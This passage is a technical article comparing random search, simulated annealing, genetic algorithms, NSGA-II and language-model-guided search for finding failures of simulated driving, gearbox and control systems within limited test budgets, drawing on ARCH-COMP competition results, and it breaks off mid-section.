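# Finding failures of AI systems with a fixed number of tests: evolutionary, Bayesian, reinforcement-learning and annealing search compared

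## The problem of finding failures with a limited number of tests

Search-based testing is a way to look for failures of an AI system, or of a machine it controls, when each test is slow or expensive. An algorithm uses the results so far to choose the next input. The simple alternative is random search, which draws each input independently of earlier results and runs as many tests as time or money allows. Engineers have used search-based testing mostly on simulated cars, aircraft and robots, and researchers now apply the same algorithms to language models and software agents. Whether an algorithm beats random search depends on what the tester hopes to find and how many tests they can run.

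*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware Mini, an open-source driving program, on a straight road where a pedestrian crosses in front of the car. The program is the system under test. An input consists of the car's target speed, the pedestrian's walking speed and the distance at which the pedestrian sets off. The input space is the set of allowed combinations of these numbers. A test is one simulated run on one input. The oracle is the rule that decides whether a test passes or fails. Here, a test fails if the car comes within one metre of the pedestrian while still moving. Because a pass or fail result doesn't show how close a run came to failure, the tester also computes a score to guide the search, such as the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian. The budget was three hours of simulation.

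In CARLA, a simulator that models the car's physics and its laser sensors, a test took about 30 seconds, so three hours allowed only about 360 tests. For a motorway lane change in another simulator, BeamNG.tech, a test took four to six minutes, so six hours allowed 60 to 90. Tests of agents that work at a computer for hours can take even longer. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) allowed agents three hours for each of 77 command-line tasks, and the median successful run took 57 minutes. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of agents on AI research tasks, reports a mean cost of model use between $3.90 and $89.90 per task, depending on the model. At the top of that range, 1,000 tests would cost about $90,000.

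### Three goals

Some testers want to find one failure quickly, which is enough to show that a system is not ready and gives an engineer a case to debug. Others want many failures, for instance to use as training data. A third goal is coverage, which means finding as many of the distinct kinds of failure as possible, so that developers don't fix one fault and ship the system with another they never saw.

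Research has concentrated on finding more failures. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021) reviewed 32 papers in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*. They classified 22 as aiming to find more failures and only four as aiming to find the first one quickly.

A method can find many failures but few kinds of failure. In the pedestrian scenario, Sorokin and colleagues ran one search with a surrogate, a fast model that predicts an input's score from past tests, and used CARLA only when the prediction was too uncertain to decide between pass and fail. This search found 164 failures per run on average, against 76 for a slower search that simulated everything in CARLA, but its failures covered only 11% of the known kinds, against 60% for the slower search. Their own method did well on both measures. It sends an input to a faster simulator when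 a trained classifier predicts that both simulators would give the same verdict, and it found 247 failures covering 94% of the kinds.

To calculate those percentages, the experimenters described each failing run by features such as speed and braking, grouped similar runs with a clustering algorithm, and counted the groups. The percentages need careful interpretation because all the groups came from failures that at least one of the compared methods had found. A kind of failure that every method missed therefore doesn't lower any method's coverage. Some other researchers count every failing run separately, some require the inputs to lie a set distance apart, and several judge by eye. Zhong and colleagues found no agreed definition of diversity, and there is little sign that researchers will agree on one soon.

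*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), the standard survey of the wider field, divides the work differently, into falsification (finding any input that makes the system violate a formally stated requirement), finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often the system fails in use. A black box is a system whose workings the tester doesn't know or can't usefully reason about, so the tester can only feed it inputs and watch what it does. The last two tasks need a model of how often each input occurs in the world. Falsification doesn't, and it is the closest match to the goal of finding one failure soon. The survey also describes coverage measures, which can be calculated without finding any failures. One is dispersion, the radius of the largest ball in the input space that contains no test. Low dispersion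 rules out a large missed failure region (a connected part of the input space where every input causes a failure), but a small one can still lie between the tests.

### What random search achieves

Suppose a share p of the input space fails, and the tester draws inputs evenly from the whole space. Each test passes with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and at least one fails with probability

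1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The average wait for the first failure follows from a short argument. Call it m. The tester always spends one test, and with probability 1 − p that test passes and leaves them exactly where they started. So m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p. (If the same input can pass on one run and fail on the next, as often happens with language models, both formulas still hold, with p as the chance that a random input fails on a single run.)

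Suppose a tester has money for 60 tests of a car approaching a pedestrian, and varies two parameters, the car's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian steps out. The system has two failure regions. One covers 2% of the parameter space, in the corner where the car is fast and the pedestrian is close, so the car can't stop in time. The other covers 0.5% and lies at low speeds, where the car stops correctly but then pulls away while the pedestrian is still crossing.

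Together the regions make p = 0.025, so random search needs 40 tests on average to reach a failure. The chance of reaching both regions takes one more step. Subtract from 1 the chance of missing the larger region and the chance of missing the smaller, then add back the chance of missing both, which the subtraction has counted twice:

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ + (1 − 0.025)ⁿ.

| Tests | Some failure | Larger region | Smaller region | Both regions |
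|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 33% | 10% | 3% |
| 60 | 78% | 70% | 26% | 18% |
| 200 | 99% | 98% | 63% | 62% |
| 600 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% | 95% |

With 60 tests, the tester will probably see a failure but probably won't learn that there are two kinds. It takes 210 tests on average to see both kinds, more than five times as many as it takes to see the first failure. This is the coupon collector's problem, named after a collector who needs one of every coupon and waits longest for the rarest. *The Search for the Laws of Automatic Random Testing* (2012) applies it to software faults.

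Even if 60 random tests all pass, the tester can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, that nearly 5% of the input space fails, which is twice the true share in the example.

### Exploration, exploitation and the score

Without a score to guide the search, a better arrangement of the 60 tests can improve only slightly on random search. If the smaller region is equally likely to lie anywhere, each test has a 0.5% chance of landing in it, so no arrangement can have more than a 60 × 0.5% = 30% chance of finding it. Random search already has a 26% chance. Spacing the tests evenly avoids near-duplicates, which adds at most 4 percentage points.

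A larger gain requires information about where failures are, which the score provides. Corso and colleagues require the score to fall below a threshold exactly when the test fails. This makes the score consistent with the oracle, but to guide a search it should also fall gradually as the input nears a failure region. If the score in the example is the smallest gap in metres, it falls from eight to five to two as the speed increases or the distance shortens. A search can follow this decrease into the larger failure region after a handful of tests.

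Exploitation means running tests near the best results so far, and exploration means running them in parts of the space the tester knows little about. Suppose the tester explores with 20 random tests and then runs the other 40 close to the test with the lowest score, which will very likely be on the slope towards the fast-and-close corner. This guided search will find many more failures than 60 random tests would, perhaps dozens, but all from one region. Its chance of finding the smaller region stays at the 10% from the first 20 tests, compared with 26% for 60 random tests.

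Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, measured the same trade-off by removing parts of their method, which searches for street images in which a vision system misses vehicles. The complete method found failures in 24% of its tests, and their spread through the input space was 0.78 on a measure based on the distances between failures. A version that only explored found failures in 11% of its tests, with a wider spread of 0.91. Removing the components for exploration and variety raised the rate to 32% but reduced the spread to 0.48. The versions differed little on the more severe failures, which each found in only 1% to 3% of its tests.

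A score can also fail to guide the search. In the example, the car waits properly just outside the smaller region and the gap stays at a comfortable three metres, so the scores there give no sign of the failures nearby. Some scores record only success or failure, as in another experiment by Parashar and colleagues, where a robot arm tried to lift an object. In that experiment, a version of their method without its exploration step did about as well as random sampling. They attribute this to the all-or-nothing score, which left the surrogate dependent on whatever failures the initial tests happened to include.

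### What a fair comparison requires

The methods must be compared using the same oracle and the same input space. Faster tests can produce spurious failures and miss real ones, so Sorokin and colleagues used the slower simulator, CARLA, to re-run every failure that any method had found in the faster one. In the pedestrian scenario, a search that used only the faster simulator ran 663 tests per budget, nearly twice as many as the CARLA search, but ended with 17 confirmed failures against 76. The input space also affects the results. If a tester in the invented example restricts one method to the upper half of the speeds, the larger region fills 4% of the remaining space, and even random search reaches it in 25 tests on average instead of 50. The restriction might be sensible, but the improvement comes from the tester's knowledge rather than the algorithm.

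A fair comparison must hold every method to the same budget in practice. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of tools that build machine-learning models automatically, describes a comparison in which two tools stopped at the time limit, while a third checked the limit only before starting each new round and so could run over. Comparing methods at more than one budget also helps, because their ranking can change. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) compares random search with Bayesian optimisation for tuning a neural network. The two perform similarly for about 1,000 seconds, and then Bayesian optimisation does better.

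Luck also affects the results. If random search with 60 tests is repeated six times in the invented example, there is a 16% chance that none of the six runs reaches the smaller region and a 19% chance that at least three do. An experimenter could therefore conclude that the same method is hopeless at coverage or rather good at it. Real runs vary as much. Over six repeats in the pedestrian scenario, the CARLA-only search found between 32 and 150 failures. *Data-Driven Search-based Software Engineering* (2018) repeats advice to run each method at least 30 times, and *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) cites a guideline of 1,000, with an exception for slow systems. Such an exception is necessary because 1,000 repeats of a three-hour search would take 125 days. With few repeats, the experimenter should at least report the effect size and a statistical test that doesn't assume a normal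 distribution. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that researchers most often leave out the effect size.

Random search belongs in every comparison. It takes almost no effort to run and has no settings to tune, and without it a reader can't tell whether a method is good or the system is easy to break.

The last requirement, and probably the easiest to neglect, is to count each method's overheads. Parashar and colleagues calculate the total as the number of tests times the resources each test uses, plus the same product for any less demanding stand-in system, plus the resources used to train the models that guide the search. When one test takes six minutes, a few seconds of calculation between tests hardly matter, but preparation can matter a great deal. Sorokin and colleagues spent 7.4 hours collecting training data for their classifier.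 Spread over six searches, this raised the average time per failure from 44 seconds to 62. Counted against a single search, it would raise the average to about 152 seconds, slightly longer than the 142 seconds for the CARLA-only search, which needed no preparation. The classifier therefore saves time only for a team that reuses it.

Tuning also uses tests. A tester who runs ten trial searches of 60 tests each to find good settings has used 600 tests, and with 600 tests random search finds both regions of the invented example 95% of the time.

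### The search methods

The methods differ mainly in how they use past scores to pick the next input. No method can be best on every problem, a result known as the no-free-lunch theorem (see "Twenty optimisers compared at four budgets").

- Simulated annealing makes random changes to a single input, accepting those that lower the score and, less and less often as the search goes on, some that raise it.
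- A genetic algorithm keeps a population of inputs and produces new ones by mixing and randomly altering those with the best scores.
- NSGA-II is a genetic algorithm for several scores at once, such as the gap to the pedestrian and the car's speed, and it favours inputs that no other input beats on all of them.
- A particle swarm moves a group of inputs through the space, drawing each towards the best point it has visited and the best point the group has found.
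- Gaussian-process optimisation, the best-known form of Bayesian optimisation, fits a surrogate that gives every untested input a predicted score and a margin of uncertainty, and uses both to choose the next test.
- Tree-structured Parzen optimisation models where the good and the bad past inputs lie, and tests inputs that are more typical of the good ones.
- Reinforcement learning trains a policy that intervenes step by step during a test, for example by steering another car, and rewards it for bringing the system closer to failure.

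Corso and colleagues give reasons to expect the families to suit different conditions. Bayesian optimisation is a natural choice when tests use a lot of resources, but Gaussian processes work poorly with many input parameters or many past tests. Evolutionary methods are not guaranteed to converge but can work in very large input spaces. Reinforcement learning handles long sequences of events and randomness in the environment, but it sometimes needs a great many tests and its training can be brittle.

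## Simulated annealing on a benchmark of control systems

Simulated annealing is the simplest of the guided methods, because it keeps only one input at a time and changes it slightly before each test. A good test of the method is ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition in which research groups run their testing tools on a shared set of simulated control systems. Many of these are hybrid systems, which mix smooth motion with sudden switches, as a car does when it changes gear. The set includes an automatic gearbox, a line of five cars, the collision-avoidance system of an F-16 fighter, and neural networks that control a levitating magnet and a steam condenser. Since 2017, the competition has had a falsification category, which measures how many simulations each tool needs to find a violation.

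### From a requirement to a score

The competition states its requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. Requirement AT1, for the gearbox model, is that the car's speed must stay at or below 120 miles per hour for the first 20 seconds. Any one run either satisfies or violates this requirement. To get a score, falsification tools calculate the run's robustness, the margin by which it satisfies the requirement. Robustness is negative when the run violates the requirement.

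The calculation starts with the simplest conditions and works outwards. "Speed at most 120" has a margin at every instant, namely 120 minus the speed. "Always" takes the smallest margin in its time window, and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. AT1 is one condition under one "always", so its robustness is

min (120 − speed(t)) over 0 ≤ t ≤ 20, or 120 minus the top speed in the first 20 seconds.

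*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) works through this example. Each input is a list of ten numbers. Seven, between 0 and 100, set the throttle at evenly spaced moments over 50 seconds, and three, between 0 and 325, set the brake. Smooth curves join the values. With the brake off, full throttle at the first three moments and none afterwards brings the car to 119.6 within the 20-second window. The robustness is about +0.4, so the test narrowly passes. The car exceeds 120 shortly after the window ends, which the requirement allows. Full throttle at all seven moments brings the car to 120.2 within the window, so the robustness is about −0.2 and the test fails.

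Even with the throttle fully open, the car exceeds the limit by only a fifth of a mile per hour, so the failures must lie in a tiny corner of the input space. Six of the ten numbers affect the first 20 seconds. If each of the six had to lie in the most extreme tenth of its range, only one random input in a million would fail.

Robustness can be a poor guide when a requirement combines quantities on different scales. AT6a requires that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) for 30 seconds, the car must stay below 35 miles per hour for the first four seconds. Because "if A then B" is equivalent to "not A, or B", the robustness is the larger of two margins, the peak engine speed minus 3,000 and 35 minus the car's top speed in the first four seconds. If the engine peaks at 3,400 rpm and the car reaches 30 miles per hour in the first four seconds, the margins are 400 and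 5, and the robustness is 400. A slightly faster start would bring the car closer to violating the speed limit, but the robustness would still be about 400 because the engine's margin is so much larger than the car's.

### How annealing searches

Nghiem, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues proposed a random walk through the inputs, guided by robustness, in *Monte-Carlo techniques for falsification of temporal properties of non-linear hybrid systems*. Their approach led to S-TaLiRo, a widely used testing toolbox whose default search is simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is named after a metalworking process in which slow cooling lets a metal's atoms settle into a stable arrangement.

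1. Draw a random input, run it and record its score.
2. Make a neighbour, which is a copy of the input with small random changes (one throttle setting might go from 80 to 86), and run that.
3. Let Δ be the neighbour's score minus the current score. If Δ is zero or negative, move to the neighbour. If Δ is positive, the neighbour is worse, but move to it anyway with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a number called the temperature.
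4. Lower the temperature slightly, for example by multiplying it by 0.95, and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when a test fails. If the walk gets stuck, restart it from a new random input at the original temperature.

The temperature controls the balance between exploration and exploitation. At T = 1, the search accepts a neighbour whose score is worse by 0.5 with probability exp(−0.5), or 61%. At T = 0.1, the probability is exp(−5), which is under 1%. As the temperature falls, the search therefore goes from often accepting worse neighbours to accepting almost only improvements.

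The temperature has the same units as the score, so a temperature that suits one requirement can work badly for another. AT2 limits the engine to 4,750 rpm, and the scores of two neighbouring inputs can easily differ by 100 rpm. At T = 1, the chance of accepting a neighbour that is worse by 100 is practically zero, so the search would only descend from the first step on.

Cooling also uses up tests. If each test multiplies the temperature by 0.95, it takes 45 tests to get from 1 to 0.1. A tester with a budget of 60 would then have 15 left for concentrating the search on its best result. Multiplying by 0.9 takes only 22 tests, but the search then settles sooner on whichever slope it has reached. Abbas and Fainekos (2012), in *Convergence proofs for Simulated Annealing falsification of safety properties*, note that annealing is known to converge to the lowest score of a continuous function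 over a closed and bounded space, though nobody had proved this for the falsification problems in earlier work. Such proofs describe the limit as the number of tests grows indefinitely, so they don't guarantee a good result within 60 tests.

Annealing is also badly suited to finding several failure regions. In the invented pedestrian example of the previous section, suppose the walk has reached the larger region, where the car can't stop in time, and must cross inputs with a gap of three metres to reach the smaller one. At T = 1, the chance of accepting a climb of 3 is exp(−3), or 5%. Climbing in six steps of 0.5 gives the same chance, because the six probabilities of 61% multiply to 5%. (This ignores the chance that the random changes point the wrong way.) At T = 0.1, the chance of making the climb is about one in ten trillion. The search can be restarted, but each new walk has to repeat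 the cooling. At 45 tests per walk, a budget of 200 allows four walks, and several of them may well end in the larger region.

### How the annealing tools have fared

In the competition described in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), each team runs its tool ten times on each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per run. The team reports how many runs found a failure and the average number of simulations those runs took. The organisers then re-run the submitted inputs to check the failures, where their software supports the model. Teams choose the shape of the input signals in one half of the competition and all use the same shape in the other half. Each run ends at its first failure, so the results measure how soon a tool finds one but not its coverage.

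Two of the 2025 tools used annealing. ATheNA applies it directly to the simulator, with a score that combines robustness with hints written by an engineer. ARIsTEO fits a surrogate to past simulations, searches the surrogate by annealing with S-TaLiRo's default settings, and runs the real simulator only to check what it finds. FReaK also uses a surrogate, but without annealing.

The table shows some of the results for free-form inputs. Each entry is the average number of simulations needed to find the first failure, counting only successful runs. If fewer than ten runs succeeded, the number of successful runs is given in brackets.

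| Requirement | Random search | ATheNA | ARIsTEO | FReaK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed at most 120 for 20 seconds | none | none | none | 4.8 |
| AT2: engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 seconds | 7.6 | 220.7 | 29.0 | 2.1 |
| AT51: first gear, once engaged, holds for 2.5 seconds | 923.0 (1) | 340.2 (4) | none | 8.7 |
| AT6b: if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm, speed stays below 50 for 8 seconds | 251.3 | 191.8 (9) | 397.0 (5) | 6.2 |
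| NN: the magnet settles near its target | 38.6 | 321.9 | 49.8 (4) | 2.0 |
| CC1: gap between the last two cars at most 40 | 10.4 | 81.4 | 27.9 | 3.6 |
| CC5: a timed rule linking two gaps between cars | 28.5 | 75.1 | 31.4 | 48.2 |
| CCx: every gap between cars stays above 7.5 | 338.1 (7) | 146.0 | 319.7 (7) | 110.5 |

Random search shows how widely the requirements differ in difficulty. On AT2 it needs 7.6 simulations on average to find a failure, which suggests that about 13% of inputs fail. On AT1, ten runs of 1,500 simulations found no failures, so with 95% confidence fewer than one input in 5,000 fails. Beating random search on AT1 would therefore be impressive. AT2 leaves little room for improvement, and annealing took 29 times as long as random search there.

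The half with fixed inputs gives a fairer comparison between annealing and random search, because the input space is the same for both. In 2025 random search falsified nine of its requirements in fewer than 50 simulations on average, and ATheNA was slower on all nine. On CC1, for example, it needed 81.4 simulations against 16.4. ATheNA did better on the harder requirements. It cut the average from 277.2 to 58.0 for the magnet and from 326.8 to 193.9 on AT6c, and it falsified CCx in all ten runs, where random search succeeded in six. Among the requirements for which random search needed between 50 and 200 simulations, ATheNA was faster on one and slower on two. Annealing seems to start paying off at roughly 200 simulations, which is bad news for anyone who can afford only 60. (For its rank among general-purpose optimisers, see "Twenty optimisers compared at four budgets".)

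These averages are rough. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives new results for ATheNA with the same settings. On AT51 with fixed inputs, its average over ten runs fell from 230.8 simulations to 85.9 by chance alone. ATheNA was still slower than random search on eight of the nine easy requirements.

ATheNA's results also include help that plain annealing doesn't get. Formica, Fan and Menghi (2022), in *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions*, define its score as

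p × robustness + (1 − p) × hand-written score,

where p is a weight between 0 and 1. To write the hints, one of them spent about five hours studying each model, and the group then needed about five minutes per requirement. Two students who had never seen the models took six minutes on average, and for five of six requirements at least one of them wrote a hint that led to a failure. Over 39 combinations of requirement and input range, with 50 runs of up to 300 simulations each, two versions of ATheNA produced 7.9% and 11.9% more failure-revealing tests than S-TaLiRo. The gain is modest, and some of it may come from tuning, since Formica and colleagues chose the weights on the same benchmark.

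ATheNA did not falsify AT1 in any of ten runs in 2025, and failed again in 2026, although the hints should have helped most on this requirement. The hand-written score rewards high throttle in the first 17 seconds and low braking in the first 25, which nearly describes an input that causes a failure. The search probably failed because annealing changes six numbers at random. Near the corner of the search space where the failures lie, only one change in 64 moves all six in the right direction, so the search stays close to the corner without entering it. The exact input limits also matter. Using the hand-written score alone, Formica and colleagues found a failure of AT1 in 2% of runs, but in 78% when they let the throttle go up to 110 and capped the brake at 100.

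### Why FReaK needs so few simulations

With free-form inputs, FReaK was the best tool on 20 of the 21 requirements that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues later used for their comparison. Annealing reduces each simulation to a single score, whereas FReaK uses the whole record of how the system's outputs changed over time. For the gearbox, the record of a single run contains thousands of values.

FReaK begins with a random simulation and fits a surrogate, called a Koopman model, to the record. This model describes the system by a set of functions of its state (at most 20 here), chosen so that their changes over time are close to linear and therefore easy to calculate. FReaK works out the range of behaviour that the surrogate allows, and an optimisation program finds the input with the lowest robustness in that range. FReaK then runs this input on the real simulator. If the test passes, it adds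 the new record to its data, refits the surrogate and tries again.

AT1 suits this method. After one or two runs, even a crude surrogate captures that speed rises with throttle, and a linear model's score is usually lowest at the extremes of the inputs. FReaK can therefore go directly to the corner of the input space that annealing has trouble reaching.

ARIsTEO ran most of its annealing steps on a surrogate, without simulating the system, so it needed only 29.0 simulations on AT2, compared with ATheNA's 220.7. But it falsified the magnet's requirement in only four of ten runs, while random search succeeded in all ten. An inaccurate surrogate can repeatedly direct the search to the wrong places.

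FReaK sometimes does worse than random search. On CC5 it averaged 48.2 simulations, against 28.5 for random search, and even ARIsTEO, the best-ranked tool there, needed 31.4. A few long runs raised FReaK's average; its median was 10 simulations, against 14 for random search. With fixed inputs, FReaK took 103.0 simulations to falsify AT54, the fourth-gear version of AT51, while random search took 47.9. Some of FReaK's best results are also hard to explain. It averaged 1.1 simulations on AT53, the third-gear version, where random search needed 18.6. FReaK starts with a random simulation, so it shouldn't succeed on the first try in nine runs of ten. Perhaps its count leaves out the first simulation, or its team chose input signals with a different shape.

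Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner in 2025 because the teams had used their own computers, some tools needed tuning for each requirement, and several covered only part of the benchmark. Counting simulations also ignores the time a tool spends calculating between them. That time matters here because the simulations can be very short. Formica and colleagues measured an average of 0.36 seconds per run of the gearbox model on a laptop, so 1,500 random tests would take nine minutes. The number of simulations is a good measure for systems that take much longer to simulate than those in the competition.

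### Flat scores

Under the gear requirements, AT51 to AT54, a gear must stay engaged for 2.5 seconds after the car shifts into it. A gear is a whole number, so the robustness can take only a few values. An input that almost makes the gearbox shift back too early gets the same score as one that comes nowhere near doing so.

When the score is flat, Δ is zero, exp(0) is 1, and annealing accepts every neighbour. It then wanders in small steps and covers less of the input space than random search, which samples a new point each time. On AT51 and AT54, the ATheNA team gave robustness no weight and used only the hand-written score. With free-form inputs, this falsified AT51 in four runs of ten, against one for random search, but it never falsified AT54, which random search falsified in three.

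Guided methods can do much worse than random search in this situation. Ernst, Zhang and Sedwards (2018), in *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input*, tested the requirement that a car in fourth gear must be going faster than 40. The score is infinite until a run reaches fourth gear, so nothing guides the search until then. Within 300 simulations, random search found a failure in 49 of 50 runs. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws inputs from a bell-shaped distribution and moves it towards the best results, found one in only six runs. Ernst and colleagues think it rarely reached fourth gear by chance. If each unsuccessful run counts as 300 simulations, the averages are 266 simulations for CMA-ES and 72 for random search. Averages over successful runs alone are 17.8 and 67.0, which makes CMA-ES look much better. ARCH-COMP's averages also leave out unsuccessful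 runs, so it is best to compare the number of successes first.

A flat score does little harm when failures are common. With free-form inputs, random search falsified AT52 in 4.1 simulations on average, and a search without guidance would probably do about as well. The shape of the input signals strongly affects how common failures are. Random search found a failure of AT51 in only one run of ten with free-form inputs, but with stepped signals it found one in every run, after 20.5 simulations on average. Sudden jumps in the throttle probably make the gearbox change gear more often.

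This can make a tool look far better than it is. ForeSee, which tries to avoid mismatched scales by scoring one part of a requirement at a time, used stepped signals in both halves. Its average of 15.0 simulations on AT51 seems impressive next to the free-form results, where random search succeeded only once. But random search with stepped signals needed only about five more simulations than ForeSee.

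### A language model that proposes the inputs

All these tools treat the ten inputs of the gearbox model as numbers, without using what they represent. A person would notice that some are throttle settings and try full throttle first. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5 mini, choose the tests so that it could use this kind of information. Their prompt contains the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the results of the last ten tests, including how the outputs changed over time and the moment that determined the robustness. GPT-5 mini proposes one test, the simulator runs it, and the result is added to the next prompt.

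The language model was tested on 21 requirements from the free-form half of the 2025 competition, with ten runs on each. Ranked by successful runs and then by average number of simulations, it came first on 14, including two ties with FReaK. It falsified six requirements, among them AT1, AT2 and CC1, on the first simulation in every run. An annealing search can do that only by luck, because it has no information about the system before its first test. On CCx the language model needed 9.0 simulations, compared with FReaK's 110.5.

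Much of this comes from the meaning of the names. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, and a prompt that contained only numbers. The model falsified AT1 in nine of ten runs, after 25.2 simulations on average. When the prompt also included the names and the requirement, it succeeded in every run, after an average of 1.4. Even 25.2 simulations is very few for a requirement that 15,000 random tests failed to falsify. The model may simply tend to try the ends of each range, which a much simpler program can also do. Ernst and colleagues' search tries extreme inputs first, and it needed 8.5 simulations to falsify an easier version of AT1 with a 30-second window. Random search needed 106.6 in the runs where it succeeded.

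Giving the model names can also make its search worse. On CC5, the smaller model did best when given only numbers, succeeding in all ten runs after an average of 12.0 simulations. When given the names and the requirement, it succeeded in five runs and averaged 59.0 simulations. The rule in CC5 links the gaps between two pairs of cars over overlapping periods, and a plausible guess about what the first driver should do may be worse than no guess.

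GPT-5 mini found no failures in ten runs on each of four requirements: AT51, AT54, the steam condenser, and a looser version of the magnet requirement, which is harder to violate because it allows larger errors. Each run was capped at 100 simulations to save money, while the competition's tools had 1,500. The cap makes the results for AT51 and AT54 hard to interpret. Random search found one failure of AT51 in about 14,400 simulations, so it would almost certainly have found none in the language model's 1,000. The cap does little to explain the result on the ordinary magnet requirement, which the model falsified in only one run of ten. Random search needs an average of 38.6 simulations to falsify that requirement, which gives it a 93% chance of finding a failure within 100. The magnet's only input is its target position, and common sense is little help in choosing a sequence of positions that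 will make a neural network fail.

Another reason for caution is that the language model's training data may have included some descriptions of what makes each system fail. The benchmark and these descriptions, including the hand-written hints for ATheNA, have been public for years, and the experiment has no unpublished system to check for this. This matters little for AT1, where full throttle obviously makes the car go fast, but more for the chasing cars.

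The method is also slow. GPT-5 mini took 81.8 seconds per test on the gearbox, while the simulation takes a fraction of a second. On AT6b it needed 4.7 simulations on average, which took more than six minutes. Random search needed 251.3 but could run them in about a minute and a half. The language model becomes faster than random search once a simulation takes longer than about 1.6 seconds. Simulations of self-driving cars take 30 seconds or more, well above that threshold.

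The 2026 competition separately tested the idea with GLLMPro, a tool that asks GPT-5 for inputs. Khandait and colleagues report its results for fixed inputs, with the full budget of 1,500 simulations. GLLMPro falsified AT1 and AT2 on the first simulation in every run, and AT6a after an average of 30.7 simulations, compared with 156.6 for random search. It was slower than random search on AT54, one of the requirements with a flat score, averaging 161 simulations against 47.9. On CC5, three of its ten runs did not falsify the requirement and the other seven averaged 250.9 simulations, while random search succeeded in all ten, averaging 37.4. GLLMPro's prompt includes the history of scores but, unlike that of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, apparently no record of how the outputs changed, which may be why it did worse on CC5.

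FReaK didn't take part in 2026, so nobody has yet compared it with the year's other newcomer, CRLFal. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning and rewards its policy at each moment of a simulation for contributing to a violation, rather than giving it a single score at the end. With a limit of 100 simulations, it falsified AT1 in all ten runs, after 30.7 simulations on average, and CC5 after 4.5.

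## Genetic algorithms, NSGA-II and particle swarms on automated parking and digit recognition

In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) found that neither genetic algorithms nor particle swarms covered the failures of an automated parking system or a handwritten-digit classifier better than random search did. Both methods move a group of inputs, often 20 to 100, so they might be expected to spread over several failure regions, whereas simulated annealing follows a single input and tends to end up in one. How each method chooses which tests to build on helps explain the result.

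### How a genetic algorithm spends its tests

A genetic algorithm works in rounds called generations. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, divide a round into choosing parents, varying them and choosing survivors. For numerical inputs, a common version goes like this:

1. Selection: draw two tests at random from the current population and take the one with the better score as a parent. Do the same again for a second parent.
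2. Crossover: mix the parents' values. If the parents have speeds a and b, simulated binary crossover gives the children speeds of ½[(1 + β)a + (1 − β)b] and ½[(1 − β)a + (1 + β)b], where β is a random number that is usually close to 1.
3. Mutation: with a small probability for each input, shift its value a little at random.
4. Survival: run the children, compare them with the existing population and keep the best.

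Suppose the parents have speeds of 20 and 30. With β = 1.2 the children get 19 and 31, and with β = 0.8 they get 21 and 29. If the parents have speeds of 24 and 25, β = 1.2 gives 23.9 and 25.1. Crossover therefore takes large steps while the population is spread out and small ones once its members are similar. This shifts the search from exploration to exploitation without a temperature parameter like annealing's. Once the population has contracted, only mutation can move the search to a new region.

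The test budget is the population size times the number of generations. The parking experiments used 40 tests in each of 50 generations, or 2,000 in all, and the digit experiments used 20 in each of 50, or 1,000. The first generation is close to random search because there are no earlier scores to guide it. For the parking system, it was a Latin hypercube sample, which divides each input's range into as many slices as there are tests and puts one test in each slice.

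With a budget of 60 tests, a random initial population of 20 leaves two guided generations. A population of five leaves eleven, but five random tests have a 2.5% chance of including one from a region that fills 0.5% of the space, compared with 10% for 20 tests. In the motorway experiments with SimFusion, Sorokin and colleagues used a population of ten, which gave them between six and nine generations in the slower simulator. On average, 16 tests per run failed. They didn't run random search for comparison, so their results don't show how much those generations contributed.

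Duplicate inputs also use up tests. The parking experiments applied crossover with probability 0.6 and mutated each of three inputs with probability ⅓. About 12% of children (0.4 × (⅔)³) undergo neither, so they are exact copies of a parent unless the program checks for duplicates. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) also discarded near-copies, removing any new input that differed from an earlier one by less than about 1.5% per parameter.

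Their experiments show what a genetic algorithm with one score can do. Humeniuk and colleagues tested two driving controllers in a simple motorway simulator. They had recorded manoeuvres by another car that led to crashes, and they replayed these from new starting positions, speeds and lanes. A crash counted only if the other car had left enough room to react. On one controller, choosing the starting conditions with a genetic algorithm found 31% more failures on average than choosing them at random, and it also found significantly more on the other. They then grouped the failures by their sequence of events, such as a lane change followed by braking. The genetic algorithm found slightly more groups than random choice, but the difference was not statistically significant. (For comparisons with Bayesian optimisation, see "Gaussian-process search with fewer than 200 tests".)

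### Ranking tests on two scores

It isn't obvious whether a collision at walking pace is worse than a near miss at high speed. A tester could combine the gap and the speed into one score, but would have to decide how many metres of gap count as much as one metre per second of speed. NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002, does not require that decision.

It relies on Pareto dominance. One test dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Take four invented tests, where a smaller gap and a higher speed both count as better:

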